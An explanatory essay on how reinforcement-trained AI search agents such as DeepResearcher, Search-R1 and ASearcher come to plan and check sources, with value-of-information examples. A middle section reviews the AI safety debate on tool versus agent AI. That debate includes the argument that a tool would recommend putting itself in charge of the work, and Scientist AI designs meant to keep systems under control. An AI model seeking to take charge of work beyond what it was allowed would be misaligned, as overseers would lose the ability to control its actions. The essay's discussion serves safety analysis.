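# How AI systems built to gather information come to reason and plan

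## Systems that gather information, and abilities nobody trained for

An information-gathering system is an AI system whose task is to find and collect information by any method. Since 2025 the best-known kind has been the search agent: a language model that issues queries, reads the results and decides what to look up next before it answers. Developers train these agents largely on questions with checkable answers. Several groups have reported that the agents also plan their work, compare sources and try another approach when a lead fails, though nobody set out to teach them to do so. Researchers often call such abilities emergent. The word covers several different claims, and people readily treat evidence for one as evidence for the others.

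Zheng, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *DeepResearcher*, connected a fairly small language model to a live web search engine and trained it on 80,000 factual questions, most of which required combining several pages. The reward depended only on whether the output had the right format and how closely the final answer matched a reference answer, so planning and consulting a second source earned no credit. Yet in one published run, the trained model starts with a list of steps, which it adjusts as results come in. In another, it finds the correct answer in its first search, then looks for confirmation before giving it.

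The researchers give four such runs as examples, all from after training, so they don't show how often the model planned or whether it already did so before training. The starting model had already learned to follow instructions. Saying that it "began" to plan therefore goes a little beyond the evidence. The runs do show that planning and checking can appear in a system whose reward takes no account of either.

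### How such a model learns

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. Training runs examples through the function, measures the error in the output, and adjusts each parameter slightly to reduce that error. A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next word or word fragment.

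In pretraining, the first stage, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection. For a text of pieces w₁, w₂, w₃ and so on, training pushes down the quantity

loss = − Σ log p(wₜ | w₁ … wₜ₋₁)

which is small when the model gave high probability to the pieces that in fact came next. A quantity that training pushes up or down in this way is a training objective. Post-training is everything that comes later. Part of it is usually imitation, in which the model learns to reproduce examples of the behaviour its developers want. Another part is reinforcement learning: the model tries things, receives a number (the reward) for how well they turned out, and actions that led to higher reward become more likely.

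Reinforcement learning works on a policy, the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. In a search agent the language model itself is the policy. The situation is the question plus everything retrieved so far, and the possible actions include sending another query, opening a page and giving an answer. If τ stands for one complete run and R(τ) for its reward, training adjusts the parameters θ so as to raise

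J(θ) = E[R(τ)]

the average reward over the runs that the policy produces. Zheng and colleagues used what the field calls an outcome reward, which scores the final answer and none of the steps on the way to it. (Their penalty for faulty format was the one addition.) This does not mean that the steps escape the training. When a run begins with a plan and ends with a good answer, the reward makes the whole run more likely, plan included. A habit that makes no difference to the answer gains nothing on average, because it appears in failures as often as in successes. A habit that helps will tend to spread, whether or not anyone had it in mind.

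Researchers measure the result with a benchmark, a fixed set of problems with a rule for scoring them. They call it transfer when training on one kind of task improves performance on another. Zheng and colleagues tested their agent on three sets of questions that were not used in its training. On Bamboogle, whose answers are not all in Wikipedia, it got 72.8% right, compared with 53.6% for an agent that had web access and a written procedure but no such training. This is transfer between similar tasks, since these questions are also answered by looking things up.

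### From crawlers to search agents

The oldest information-gathering systems on the web are crawlers, the programs that collect pages for search engines. A crawler starts from a list of addresses, fetches a page, adds any new links it finds there to the list and moves to the next address. Programmers set the order of visits and the rules about which sites to skip. A plain crawler can collect billions of pages this way without being given a question to answer.

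In 2021 OpenAI had a language model choose the next page. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) built a text-only browser for GPT-3, then the company's main language model, with a short list of commands: send a query to Bing, follow a link, scroll, find a phrase, quote a passage, go back, and stop and answer. (Facebook AI Research had published work on language models with access to a search engine about six months earlier.) GPT-3 could not use the browser at first because pretraining had not taught it the command format, so it learned by imitation from about 6,000 records of humans answering questions in the same browser.

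The researchers then gathered about 21,500 human judgements on pairs of answers and used most of them to train a second network to predict which answer people would prefer. The best version of WebGPT produced 64 answers to each question and kept the one that this second network scored highest. Human judges preferred its answers to those of the human demonstrators 56% of the time. Nakano and colleagues point out that imitation alone would not be expected to pass 50%. The preference data must therefore have added something. Still, WebGPT is a poor example of untaught research habits, because when it followed a promising link or quoted several sources, it was copying, command by command, what its demonstrators had done.

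Products sold as "deep research" brought a change of method. Google introduced its version in December 2024, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google upgrades Gemini Deep Research's search and problem-solving capabilities* (2025). OpenAI followed in February 2025 with a product of the same name, which worked on a request for 5 to 30 minutes and returned a report with citations. OpenAI trained its model by reinforcement learning on difficult browsing and reasoning tasks. According to OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* (2025), the model "learned to plan and execute a multi-step trajectory" through that training, going back and changing direction where necessary. OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025) reports that even the basic skills of searching, clicking and scrolling came from reinforcement learning.

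It is harder to say whether anything in that training rewarded planning directly. A second model graded the answers, comparing some with a reference answer and marking others, on more open-ended tasks, against a rubric (a list of things a good response should contain). Comparison with a reference answer doesn't reward method, but a rubric might, for instance if it includes agreement between independent sources. Zheng and colleagues complain that OpenAI has still not disclosed the details of its method. Their own system is much weaker, but it is a better test case because anyone can read how it was rewarded.

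By 2026 search agents had become ordinary products. *SearchArt* (2026) lists examples from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Perplexity, along with the Chinese system Kimi-Researcher. In April, *Deep Research Max* (Haas and Tadepalli, 2026) announced two new Google agents that draw on both the web and a customer's own sources. In October the Chinese developer DeepSeek opened its search engine to people building their own agents (TechNode, *DeepSeek launches web search and page-fetching APIs for AI agents*, 2026).

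Performance had also risen fast. The usual measure is BrowseComp, an OpenAI benchmark of more than 1,000 online research tasks. SiliconANGLE's *Google launches AI research agents powered by Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 85.9 on it in April 2026. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September announcement of that model, lists Astra at 91.5%, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 at 90.8% and OpenAI's previous model at 90.4%. These scores are so high and so close together that BrowseComp no longer distinguishes the leading systems well.

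Small open models are well behind, but researchers can inspect how they were made. In *DR Tulu 2*, Chen, Faria and colleagues trained a model with about four billion parameters as a search agent using only reinforcement learning, without giving it a stronger model's runs to imitate. It scored 44.6% on BrowseComp. They report that a single attempt at a question in this kind of training often takes hundreds of searches. The agent that Zheng and colleagues trained in 2025 was limited to ten tool calls per question, so both the room for planning and the need for it have grown a great deal.

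Each of these agents combines a language model with other software. In *Agentic Large Language Models*, van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) call this software the "harness": ordinary code that assembles the model's instructions, carries out its queries and returns the results. The distinction matters whenever someone credits a model with planning. According to *SearchArt*, most deep research systems still owe their research abilities largely to workflows that people designed around the model. If a programmer wrote the harness to prompt the model for a plan first, the idea of planning came from the programmer. The harness that Zheng and colleagues used required the model to write out some reasoning before every action, so the model had a place to write a plan even before training began.

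### Gathering text and learning from gathered text

A language model without tools learns to predict text that engineers gathered for it, much of it with crawlers, and then answers from what its parameters have retained. Crawlers gather text constantly but learn nothing from it. A modern search agent combines a model trained on text that others gathered with the ability to gather more.

This makes it hard to tell whether a search agent succeeded by searching, since it may have been able to answer from memory. Zheng and colleagues therefore put each candidate training question to the original model ten times without web access, and discarded the question if any response contained the correct answer. Otherwise the model could have earned its reward without learning to look anything up.

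No such filter exists for skills. Pretraining text is full of project plans, laboratory notes, detective stories and advice on checking sources, so a model that predicts it well has practised producing plans before it makes its first query. Nakano and colleagues credited pretraining with many of the abilities WebGPT needed, including reading comprehension and composing answers, while the demonstrations taught it to use the browser. When a later agent plans, its training in looking things up may have created the ability or only led the agent to use an existing one more often, and the final score can be the same in both cases.

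### Three claims inside one word

In his 1972 essay "More Is Different", the physicist Philip Anderson popularised the idea that a quantitative change in a system can produce new behaviour. Jason Wei and Rishi Bommasani applied it to AI in Stanford HAI's *Examining Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2022), where an ability counts as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. For search agents, the definition must also cover versions of the same model with less and more training. It requires only that the ability be absent before the change and present after it. It leaves open what training rewarded, how quickly the ability appeared and whether anyone predicted it. Writers often use "emergent" to make claims about one or more of these things too, and each claim needs its own evidence.

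Here, an ability counts as unrewarded if the training objective contains no term for it. Wei and Bommasani give the example of GPT-3, which could multiply two-digit numbers although nobody had explicitly trained it to. Next-word prediction still rewarded multiplication indirectly, because text collections contain arithmetic, and a model that can work out the digits after an equals sign will predict those passages slightly better. A plan is rewarded in much the same way, through the answer it leads to. An ability that contributed nothing to the objective would be a far stranger discovery. Researchers can check the objective and the training data to determine whether an ability was directly rewarded.

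Whether an ability seems to appear suddenly depends partly on what its scores are plotted against. Wei and Bommasani plot accuracy against the amount of computation used in training. On arithmetic, college-level exam questions and a test of word meanings, models score no better than chance up to a certain amount of computation, then well above chance. They describe a similar threshold for chain-of-thought prompting, which means asking a model to write intermediate steps before its answer. On grade-school mathematics problems, this did worse than asking for the answer directly until training reached about 10²² arithmetic operations, and substantially better after that. The same ability might look sudden when one compares models of different sizes and gradual when one follows a single model through its training. Checking this requires scores at many points along the chosen axis, and the choice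 of score can also affect the shape of the curve.

Whether an ability was unpredicted depends on people and their forecasting methods. Wei and Bommasani hold that one could not have foreseen the jumps by simply extrapolating from the performance of smaller models. That claim covers only one method, and a better one might predict the jumps without any change to the model. An ability may also have gone unpredicted because nobody tried to predict it, so the relevant evidence is a dated forecast.

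An ability can be unrewarded, abrupt or surprising without being all three. The agent that Zheng and colleagues trained was not rewarded for planning, but there is no sign that its planning appeared abruptly. Its average answer score, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose gradually during training from 0.375 to around 0.55, and its responses grew longer. These curves track answers and effort rather than plans, so they could miss a jump in planning itself. The planning was also not much of a surprise by then, since OpenAI had announced two months earlier that reinforcement learning on browsing tasks had taught its own model to plan. GPT-3's multiplication was unrewarded, abrupt and surprising, on Wei and Bommasani's account. A rewarded ability could also appear abruptly. A model trained only on multiplication, with a reward for every correct product, might fail for most of its training and then improve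 within a short stretch.

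## Why deciding what to look up takes planning

Zheng and colleagues did not reward their agent for planning, yet plans appeared in its runs. The task may be part of the reason. Some look-ups are worth making only because of what they allow the agent to look up next, and an agent that judges each look-up on its own will skip them. Statisticians and decision theorists worked out the mathematics of this long before search agents existed.

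### Beliefs, look-ups and a budget

In the standard formulation, the agent does not know the answer to the question or, usually, where to find it. Its belief assigns a probability to every combination of these hidden facts. At each step, it either makes a look-up or gives its final answer. A look-up returns an observation, which may be a useful page or nothing. The agent then updates its belief by Bayes' rule, multiplying the probability of each possibility by the chance of the observation if that possibility were true, then rescaling the results to add up to 1. Either a budget limits the number of look-ups or each one carries a penalty.

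Krause and Guestrin (2014), in *Optimal Value of Information in Graphical Models*, apply this scheme to temperature sensors in a building, where every reading uses up energy. They trace the idea to work in statistics by Lindley (1956) and in decision analysis by Howard (1966). Its central quantity is the value of information:

value of a look-up = expected result with the observation − expected result without it − cost of the look-up

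The first term is an average over possible observations, since the agent has to choose before it knows what it will find. An observation that could not change the agent's decision has no value, however interesting it is. (Some writers leave out the cost and call what remains after subtracting it the net value.)

The definition leaves one thing open, and planning comes in there. "With the observation" could mean that the agent answers as soon as it has seen the result, or that it may go on looking. In the second case the value of a look-up depends on what the agent will do afterwards. Write V₀(b) for the chance of being right if the agent with belief b answers now, and Vₖ(b) for the best it can expect with k look-ups left, each at cost c. Then

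Vₖ(b) = the larger of V₀(b) and maxₐ [ Σₒ P(o | b, a) Vₖ₋₁(b′) − c ]

where a is a look-up, o is a possible observation and b′ is the belief after seeing it. To work out Vₖ the agent needs Vₖ₋₁ for every belief it might end up with, and so on down to V₀. It chooses an action by comparing what the action would lead to several steps later, which is what planning means here.

### Four archives and an index

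Suppose the answer to a question is equally likely to be yes or no, and the record that settles it is equally likely to be in any of four archives. An index lists which archive has the record but not what the record contains. The agent may make two look-ups without penalty and then has to answer.

Taken on its own, the first look-up helps more if the agent opens an archive than if it reads the index. If the agent opens an archive at random, it finds the record a quarter of the time and is then certain to be right. Otherwise it guesses. Its expected accuracy is ¼ × 1 + ¾ × ½ = 0.625, compared with 0.5 for guessing straight away, so the look-up raises its accuracy by 0.125. If the agent reads the index, it learns where the record is but not whether the answer is yes or no, so its accuracy stays at 0.5.

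An agent that looks one step ahead therefore opens an archive. If that archive is empty, it opens another for the same reason. It finds the record half the time and ends with an accuracy of 0.75. An agent that looks two steps ahead reads the index, opens the archive listed there and is always right.

| First look-up | Second look-up | Expected accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.5 |
| An archive | The index | 0.625 |
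| The index | An archive picked at random | 0.625 |
| An archive | Another archive | 0.75 |
| The index | The archive it lists | 1.0 |

Consulting the index first raises accuracy by 0.5, but only if the agent bases its second look-up on what the index showed. Consulting it last adds nothing. Krause and Guestrin call this kind of strategy a conditional plan, and contrast it with picking a set of observations in advance. Here, the best pair the agent could choose in advance is two archives, which gives an accuracy of 0.75.

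A penalty for each look-up makes short-sightedness worse. If the penalty is 0.15, opening one archive has a value of 0.125 − 0.15 = −0.025, so the one-step agent guesses instead. The full plan still has a value of 1.0 − 0.30 = 0.70. *An Approximate Nonmyopic Computation for Value of Information* (Heckerman, Horvitz and Middleton, 1991) describes this failure in medical expert systems, where a program may reject every single test even though a pair of tests would justify its cost. Its remedy is to rank the tests by individual value, then evaluate the top two together, the top three, and so on. This would not help with the archives, because the index ranks last and the method values a group of tests as a fixed set, whereas the index is useful only if the second look-up can depend on the result of the first.

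One-step choice still often does well. Heckerman and colleagues cite a 1968 study in which it did not significantly reduce the accuracy of a program for diagnosing congenital heart disease. They also cite a proof that it is optimal under certain conditions, including that the hypothesis fully determines the evidence. The archives violate that condition because what the agent finds in an archive depends on where the record is as well as on what the answer is. Anything that has to be located before it can be read is likely to violate it too, and the web contains many such things.

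Perfect planning is infeasible for real research. With five possible look-ups and three possible results of each, there are 15 possible sequences of look-ups and results after one step and about 577 billion after ten. Krause and Guestrin found efficient exact methods for variables linked in a chain, such as one sensor's readings over time. For polytrees, which are branching networks without loops, they proved that choosing the best observations is in a class of problems that computer scientists believe are much harder than NP-complete ones. They also point out that choosing one step at a time isn't guaranteed to work well in general. A search agent must therefore use shortcuts, which its designers can either write in or leave it to learn in training.

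### What a reward for answers can and cannot produce

An agent rewarded with 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one averages 0.75 if it opens two archives and 1.0 if it uses the index properly. Training that raises average reward therefore tends to favour the two-step strategy of using the index, even though the reward depends only on the final answer.

Training may not find that strategy. At first, a model might sometimes read the index but ignore it and open an archive at random. Those runs average 0.625, which is worse than the 0.75 from opening two archives, so training makes the model read the index less often. If the model opens the listed archive with probability q after reading the index, and otherwise picks at random, its accuracy is 0.625 + 0.375q, which exceeds 0.75 only when q is above one third. Below that threshold, training can still reinforce reading the index and then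 opening the listed archive, because those runs always earn the full reward, but the model has to keep producing them for long enough. A language model that learned what an index is for from its pretraining text probably starts above the threshold, while one that began with random parameters would not.

Success also doesn't show that the agent has learned to plan in general. An agent can score 1.0 by following the fixed rule "read the index first, then open what it lists," without comparing any options. To distinguish this from planning, we have to change the problem. With only one look-up left, an agent following the rule uses it on the index and scores 0.5, while a planner opens an archive and scores 0.625. If the index is right only 40% of the time, an agent that follows it scores 0.70, and a planner does better by opening two archives. If an agent adapted to many such changes, its behavior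 would be hard to explain with any short list of rules. A later section covers a theorem about general agents that makes one version of this idea precise.

### A value calculation written in by hand

Programmers can also supply the calculation themselves. Cooper, Wadhawan and colleagues (2025) did this in *The Curious Language Model* with CuriosiTree, a procedure that works with an existing language model and needs no further training. They tested it on simulated medical diagnosis, in which the model plays a clinician who starts with no information. At each turn, the model can reason in writing or consult Wikipedia (cost 1 each), ask the patient a question (cost 2) or order a laboratory test (cost 3).

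At every turn the model first lists the likeliest diagnoses with a probability for each. If the top one passes a set threshold, it gives that diagnosis. Otherwise it proposes five actions of each kind, and the program scores all twenty by

expected information gain − λ × cost

Information gain is the drop in entropy, which measures how widely the probabilities are spread over the possible diagnoses. The constant λ, set to 0.1 in these tests, determines how heavily cost counts. To estimate the gain, the program has the model predict the result of each action under each candidate diagnosis, then mark which diagnoses that result would not rule out. The program carries out the action with the highest score and repeats the process. If the budget runs out, it declines to answer.

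In 50 runs with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and a lupus patient simulated by a language model, CuriosiTree reached the right diagnosis more often, and at lower cost, than either picking actions at random or letting the model rate them by its own judgement. The explicit formula therefore helped, at least in this setup, but it is only as good as the probabilities it uses. Cooper and colleagues examined 95 steps of written reasoning and found that 62% had reduced the entropy, though a reasoning step adds no new evidence. In one successful run, the model asked two questions and then moved towards the threshold by making three nearly identical remarks about sunlight, joint pain and lupus.

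CuriosiTree also looks only one step ahead. In the archive problem, its formula values opening an archive at a quarter of a bit of information about the answer and reading the index at zero, so it would open archives and end at 0.75. For the same reason, it gives no value to a medical test whose only use is to show which test to order next. CuriosiTree weighs questions against laboratory tests using a formula that people wrote, so the weighing is not emergent.

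### The dispute over tool AI

Working out a plan and carrying it out are separate steps, and a long-running argument about AI safety is about whether they can be kept apart. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised a research group that he thought assumed advanced AI would pursue goals of its own. He proposed "tool AI" as a safer and more natural design. Both a tool and an agent use the data they have to calculate which action would maximise some quantity. An agent then performs the action, whereas a tool displays it, along with its likely effects, for a person to use or ignore. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which compares routes and leaves the driving to the user.

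The archive example supports him on one point, that a tool can plan as well as any agent. If the tool displays "read the index, then open the archive it lists" and a librarian carries out both steps, the accuracy is 1.0. But somebody has to fetch the data, because a tool limited to what it already has stays at 0.5.

Karnofsky had anticipated the objection that gathering data is itself a kind of action. He replied that a tool treats its data as fixed and can explain what further data would be useful for people to collect. He also allowed it a set of simple, safe actions chosen in advance, such as sending queries to Google, with more freedom as people gained confidence in it. That exception arguably covers a search agent that only sends queries and reads pages, and some of these agents now make hundreds of queries for a single question.

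The essayist Gwern Branwen replied in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that tools would lose out to agents. One of his arguments is economic. If human review takes up half the time of a process, improving the AI can at most double the speed of the process. The delay hardly matters when there are two archives to visit, but if a person had to approve each of hundreds of look-ups, it would make the system useless for most purposes.

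His other argument is that systems which choose their own data and actions will also be more intelligent. He gives a proof that he calls trivial. An agent can always decline to act, in which case it does as well as a tool, and it does better where acting helps. The proof requires that the agent have enough data to learn when acting is useless, and a horizon long enough for exploration to help. In the archive example, the outcome depends on the horizon. An agent that is free to open anything but looks only one step ahead gets 0.75, while a tool that plans two steps ahead and has a librarian gets 1.0.

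Branwen's claim that choosing data beats receiving it passively is better supported. He cites a result from active learning, the study of systems that select their own training examples. On a simple problem, a learner needs a number of random examples proportional to 1/ε to bring its error down to ε, but only a number proportional to log(1/ε) if it picks the examples itself. For an error of one in a thousand, that is roughly 1,000 examples against 10, ignoring constants. The learner that picks its examples can halve the remaining possibilities each time, which takes no planning beyond the next step. Choosing data can therefore be very valuable even when foresight adds nothing, though in the archives problem foresight adds a great deal.

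He also mentions AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, which first learned by predicting human moves and then rose from professional to superhuman strength by playing against itself. Self-play gave the program new positions to learn from, but it also changed the goal from predicting moves to winning, so we can't tell from this example how much the choice of data contributed.

Other critics doubt that a tool would stay a tool. *Tools want to become agents* argues that a tool asked for the most efficient plan would often recommend putting itself in charge of the work. In the archives example, this is true as soon as the plan has to account for the librarian's time, though a person would still have to accept the recommendation. *Aren’t AIs just tools?*, part of the If Anyone Builds It online companion to a book on the dangers of AI, claims that systems trained to be more effective tend to become more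 driven and more like agents. The archives example supports a modest form of this claim, since rewarding correct answers favours choosing look-ups with later ones in mind, but it doesn't support the idea that the agent would come to want anything beyond the answer.

### A scientist that does not act

The most developed proposal for a system that informs without acting is Scientist AI, which Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) describe in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. One part of the system generates theories that could explain a body of data, and another uses those theories, weighted by their probability, to answer questions. The researchers hold that a dangerous agent needs intelligence, means of acting on the world, and goals. Scientist AI is meant to have intelligence but very limited means of acting and no goals. It learns from a fixed dataset and starts afresh with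 every question. Bengio and colleagues note that one could turn it into an agent by feeding its own outputs and new observations into the next question. A search agent does this after every page it reads.

Science needs new data, though, so the system has a separate generator that suggests experiments, favouring those that would yield the most information about which theory is true. People carry them out and add the results to the dataset. Choosing steps this way works surprisingly well for the archives. If each combination of answer and location counts as a theory, there are eight equally likely theories, or 3 bits of uncertainty. Reading the index leaves two theories and so gains 2 bits, while opening an archive gains about 1.06 bits on average. A rule that always took the most informative step would therefore read the index first and then open the right archive, without looking further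 ahead than CuriosiTree does. It succeeds because it counts information about where the record is, whereas CuriosiTree counts only information about the answer.

Choosing each step by how much information it yields has limits. Suppose there is also a ledger that would settle an unrelated question with 16 equally likely answers. Reading it gains 4 bits, so the rule would start there unless someone had first excluded theories with no bearing on the original question. And if the archives admit only holders of a reader's card, applying for the card yields no information. Any rule that scores the next step by its information will rank the application last, though nothing else can succeed without it. Cases like this require planning beyond the next step, whoever or whatever carries out the plan.

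In the current version of the proposal, ordinary code around the predictor (the "scaffold") handles the choice of actions. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, train the predictor on a fixed dataset and never reward it for the effects of its predictions, so training does not reward it for influencing what data people collect later. Results gathered after deployment can be added to the dataset only for a later training run. When a task calls for action, the scaffold queries the predictor about the consequences of each option and blocks options whose predicted risk of harm is too high. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of a scaffold that proposes to install a software patch while the predictor forecasts the consequences.

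In the archives example, such a scaffold could use the network to estimate the probability of a correct answer under each two-step plan, compare the estimates and request the index. The system as a whole would then plan, but the planning would happen in code that anyone could inspect, and the network would only predict. Bengio and colleagues argue mathematically that, under stated assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. Their argument does not cover the safety of agentic scaffolds built on top of it, and in this design the scaffold would decide what to look up. In the search agents that companies now sell, by contrast, a single network both predicts what a look-up might yield and chooses whether to make it.

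## How search agents are trained and what behaviour appears

Such a network learns from rewards how to choose what to look up, rather than following rules written by a programmer. Zheng and colleagues published enough about their search agent, DeepResearcher, for an outsider to follow one training step from a question to a change in the model's parameters.

### One training step

DeepResearcher started as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with about seven billion parameters. At each training step, the model attempts 256 questions 16 times each, for a total of 4,096 runs. It must begin each run by reasoning in writing. It then sends a query to a search engine and receives ten results, each with a title, an address and a short extract. If it asks to open a page, a separate reading agent reads the page in segments, notes anything relevant and decides whether to continue. The designers assumed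 that a page with an irrelevant opening is probably not worth finishing, so the model did not have to learn this. The notes go into the model's input, the model reasons again, and the cycle repeats until it answers.

The reward is −1 if the format is wrong. Otherwise it is the F1 score, which measures how far the words of the answer overlap with those of the reference answer:

F1 = 2 × words in common ÷ (words in the answer + words in the reference)

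Capitals and punctuation don't count. Take an invented question, "Which pianist married the composer of the opera *Genoveva*?", with the reference answer "Clara Schumann". Four attempts might go like this:

| Attempt | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Looks up the composer, then his wife, and answers "Clara Schumann" | 1 | 1.18 |
| Stops after finding the composer and answers "Robert Schumann" | 0.5 | 0.51 |
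| Admits that it could not find the answer | 0 | −0.17 |
| Finds "Clara Schumann" but omits the markers around the answer | −1 | −1.52 |

"Robert Schumann" is the wrong person, but the answer receives half the reward because half the words match. The attempt that admits not knowing the answer receives nothing, the same as a wild guess. The last attempt receives the lowest reward even though its answer is right.

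The advantage in the last column comes from Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the reinforcement learning method that Zheng and colleagues used. GRPO compares each attempt with the other attempts at the same question:

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Here the average is 0.125 and the standard deviation, which measures how spread out the rewards are, is about 0.74. Training then adjusts the parameters θ to raise

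J(θ) = E[ (1/G) Σᵢ min(ρᵢAᵢ, clip(ρᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Aᵢ) − β D(πθ ‖ πref) ]

G is the number of attempts in the group, four in the example and 16 in the real training. The ratio ρᵢ is the probability that the current model gives to attempt i, divided by the probability the model gave it when the attempt was generated. Clipping this ratio to a narrow band around 1 removes the incentive to change the model too much based on one batch. The last term penalises the model for moving away from a reference copy.

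Zheng and colleagues made only one update per batch. At that moment the current model is still the one that produced the runs, so every ρᵢ equals 1 and the clipping does nothing. Leaving aside the drift penalty, the parameters move in the direction

(1/G) Σᵢ Aᵢ ∇ log πθ(yᵢ | x)

where x is the question, yᵢ is everything the model wrote in attempt i, and ∇ log πθ(yᵢ | x) is the direction that makes this text more probable. The logarithm is a sum over all the pieces of text in the attempt. Reasoning, queries and answer therefore all carry the same weight, Aᵢ.

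None of these formulas has a term for a plan, which enters only as some of the words in yᵢ. If the first and third attempts in the table opened with the same plan, the update would raise the probability of its words with a weight of 1.18 for the first attempt and lower it with a weight of 0.17 for the third, whether the plan was good or bad. A pointless query in the first attempt would also get a weight of 1.18. If all the attempts at a question earn the same reward, every advantage is zero, so the model learns only from questions on which its attempts earn different rewards.

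A run also includes text returned from the web, which the model did not write. Zheng and colleagues mask this text, which means leaving it out of the sum. Without masking, a successful run would also train the model to produce the web pages it read. In *Search-R1*, Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained an agent with and without masking. Its average accuracy on seven sets of questions was 43.1% with masking and 34.3% without.

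### Results and selected runs

DeepResearcher answered 66.6% of the questions in 2WikiMultiHopQA, which require facts from more than one Wikipedia article. Search-o1, an agent that relied on written instructions and also had web access, answered 37.7%. This 28.9-point gap was DeepResearcher's largest over an instructed agent. Its largest gain over an agent trained on a fixed text collection was 7.2 points, on Bamboogle, where R1-Searcher got 65.6%. That gap is only nine questions, because Bamboogle has 125. On the other six benchmarks, DeepResearcher's lead over the best trained rival ranged from 0.8 to 5.9 points.

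A language model judged those answers. When scored by word overlap, the measure that training had optimised, DeepResearcher was behind Search-R1 on two of the seven benchmarks. Zheng and colleagues attribute DeepResearcher's advantage to training on the live web. They may be right, but the rival agents also differed in their training questions, rewards and handling of pages, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of training on the live web.

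Besides planning and cross-checking, the model in the published runs reflects on its searches and admits failure. In one run, it notices that the retrieved material does not quite fit the question and rewrites its query. In another, it fails to find the answer and declines to give one. Zheng and colleagues do not report how often any of the four behaviours occurs, but they did count tool calls, which rose during training. On the hardest questions, which require four linked facts, the number was still rising after 34 training steps.

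Unlike the other three behaviours, admitting failure cannot earn reward through the final answer. A correctly formatted admission scores no higher than a wrong answer, and lower than a wrong answer that shares a word with the reference answer. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that the usual measures do not account for this kind of honesty. The behaviour may well have carried over from the starting model's earlier post-training, but this is a guess without knowing how often that model admitted failure.

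### Search-R1 and ASearcher

Search-R1 appeared a month before DeepResearcher and uses an even simpler reward, which is 1 if the answer exactly matches the reference and 0 otherwise, with no separate penalty for format. Under this rule, the answer "Robert Schumann" would earn nothing. The agent searches a 2018 copy of Wikipedia and receives three passages per query. By default, Jin, Zeng and colleagues trained it with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which trains a second network to estimate the expected reward, whereas GRPO uses the group average. The agent learned faster with GRPO, but its rewards collapsed after many steps, while training with PPO was more stable.

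The instructions set no limit on searches and told the model to reason whenever it received new information. Jin, Zeng and colleagues deliberately did not tell it to reflect or to follow any particular method. But when the model produced neither a valid query nor an answer, their code inserted text that reads like reflection: "My action is not correct. Let me rethink." Any count of self-corrections in these runs would have to exclude that text.

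With the larger of the two models, the agent learned to search more often as training went on. Its responses became shorter at first, as it dropped filler, then grew longer after about 100 steps. Much of that growth came from the retrieved passages, which count towards the length, so longer responses are weak evidence of more reasoning. A version trained on the same data without a search engine averaged 27.6% accuracy, against 43.1% for Search-R1. The difference shows the combined value of having a search engine and learning to use it, but not how much each contributes.

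*Beyond Ten Turns* (Gao, Fu and colleagues, 2025) reports that Search-R1 was limited to about four turns in training, and argues that agents cannot learn complex strategies under such limits. The paper's own agent, ASearcher, can take up to 128 turns. Some of its runs therefore last far longer than others, so the training software updates the model with finished runs while slower ones continue.

Long runs are little use if the questions are easy, so Gao and colleagues had a language model make them harder. The model could "inject" a fact, replacing a person's name with a description of something the person did, or "fuzz" a detail by making it vaguer. One question began as "When was Michael P. Hein born?" After two injections, it asked about a county executive who had allowed the Catskill Mountain Railroad to keep running, and fuzzing changed the railroad to "a historic mountain railway".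 An agent then has to identify the railway before it can identify the man, the same dependence as with the archives and their index. From 14,000 starting questions, this process produced 134,000, of which 25,600 required tools.

ASearcher's main version started from QwQ-32B, a model that had already learned to reason through reinforcement learning. Further training raised its score on xBench-DeepSearch to 42.1, a relative gain of 46.7%, and its score on GAIA to 52.8, a relative gain of 20.8%. Both benchmarks require tools. During training, some of its runs exceeded 40 tool calls. Gao, Fu and colleagues later reported scores of 51.1 and 58.1 on the same benchmarks in *Unlocking Long-Horizon Agentic Search with Large-Scale End-to-End RL* (2026).

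The evidence about ASearcher's behaviour comes from one GAIA question with four unknowns. A 32-billion-parameter version of Search-R1 sent vague queries and drew conclusions that its search results did not support. ASearcher listed the candidate answers, inferred the right one by connecting two papers, and used further turns to check it. Search-R1 had no browser and a different starting model, so we can learn little about the effect of ASearcher's training from this comparison. Search-o1 is a fairer comparison, since it ran on QwQ without search training. It found the right articles through many tool calls, but missed the key information in them and did not correct its mistake. This suggests training improved how the agent used the pages it found, but one question cannot show how often that happens.

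### Kimi-Researcher and Humanity's Last Exam

Moonshot AI's *Kimi-Researcher* (2025) describes an agent that averages 23 reasoning steps and visits more than 200 web addresses per task. In June 2025 the agent scored 26.9% on Humanity's Last Exam, up from 8.6% before reinforcement learning. When given four attempts per question, it answered 40.17% of the questions correctly at least once.

Moonshot AI used an outcome reward, with a twist that favours short runs. If a correct run has T steps, step i receives

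r × γ^(T − i)

where r is the reward for the answer and γ is a number between 0 and 1. The company does not give its value. If it were 0.95, the first action would earn 0.63 in a correct run of ten steps but only 0.23 in one of thirty. An extra step to check the answer lowers the reward for every step before it, so checking pays only if it makes a correct answer sufficiently more likely. This reward still has no term for planning, but it does affect which plans are worth making.

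The rise from 8.6% to 26.9% doesn't measure how much the agent learned from gathering information, because its training included tasks chosen to require heavy reasoning as well as tasks that required tools, and it could write and run code. The exam is also an odd measure of skill at looking things up. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and a consortium of contributors (2026), in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, describe it as a test at the frontier of human knowledge, and its questions are meant to resist quick answers from the internet. An agent could improve on it by researching better, reasoning better or calculating in code, and Moonshot AI doesn't report how much each contributed.

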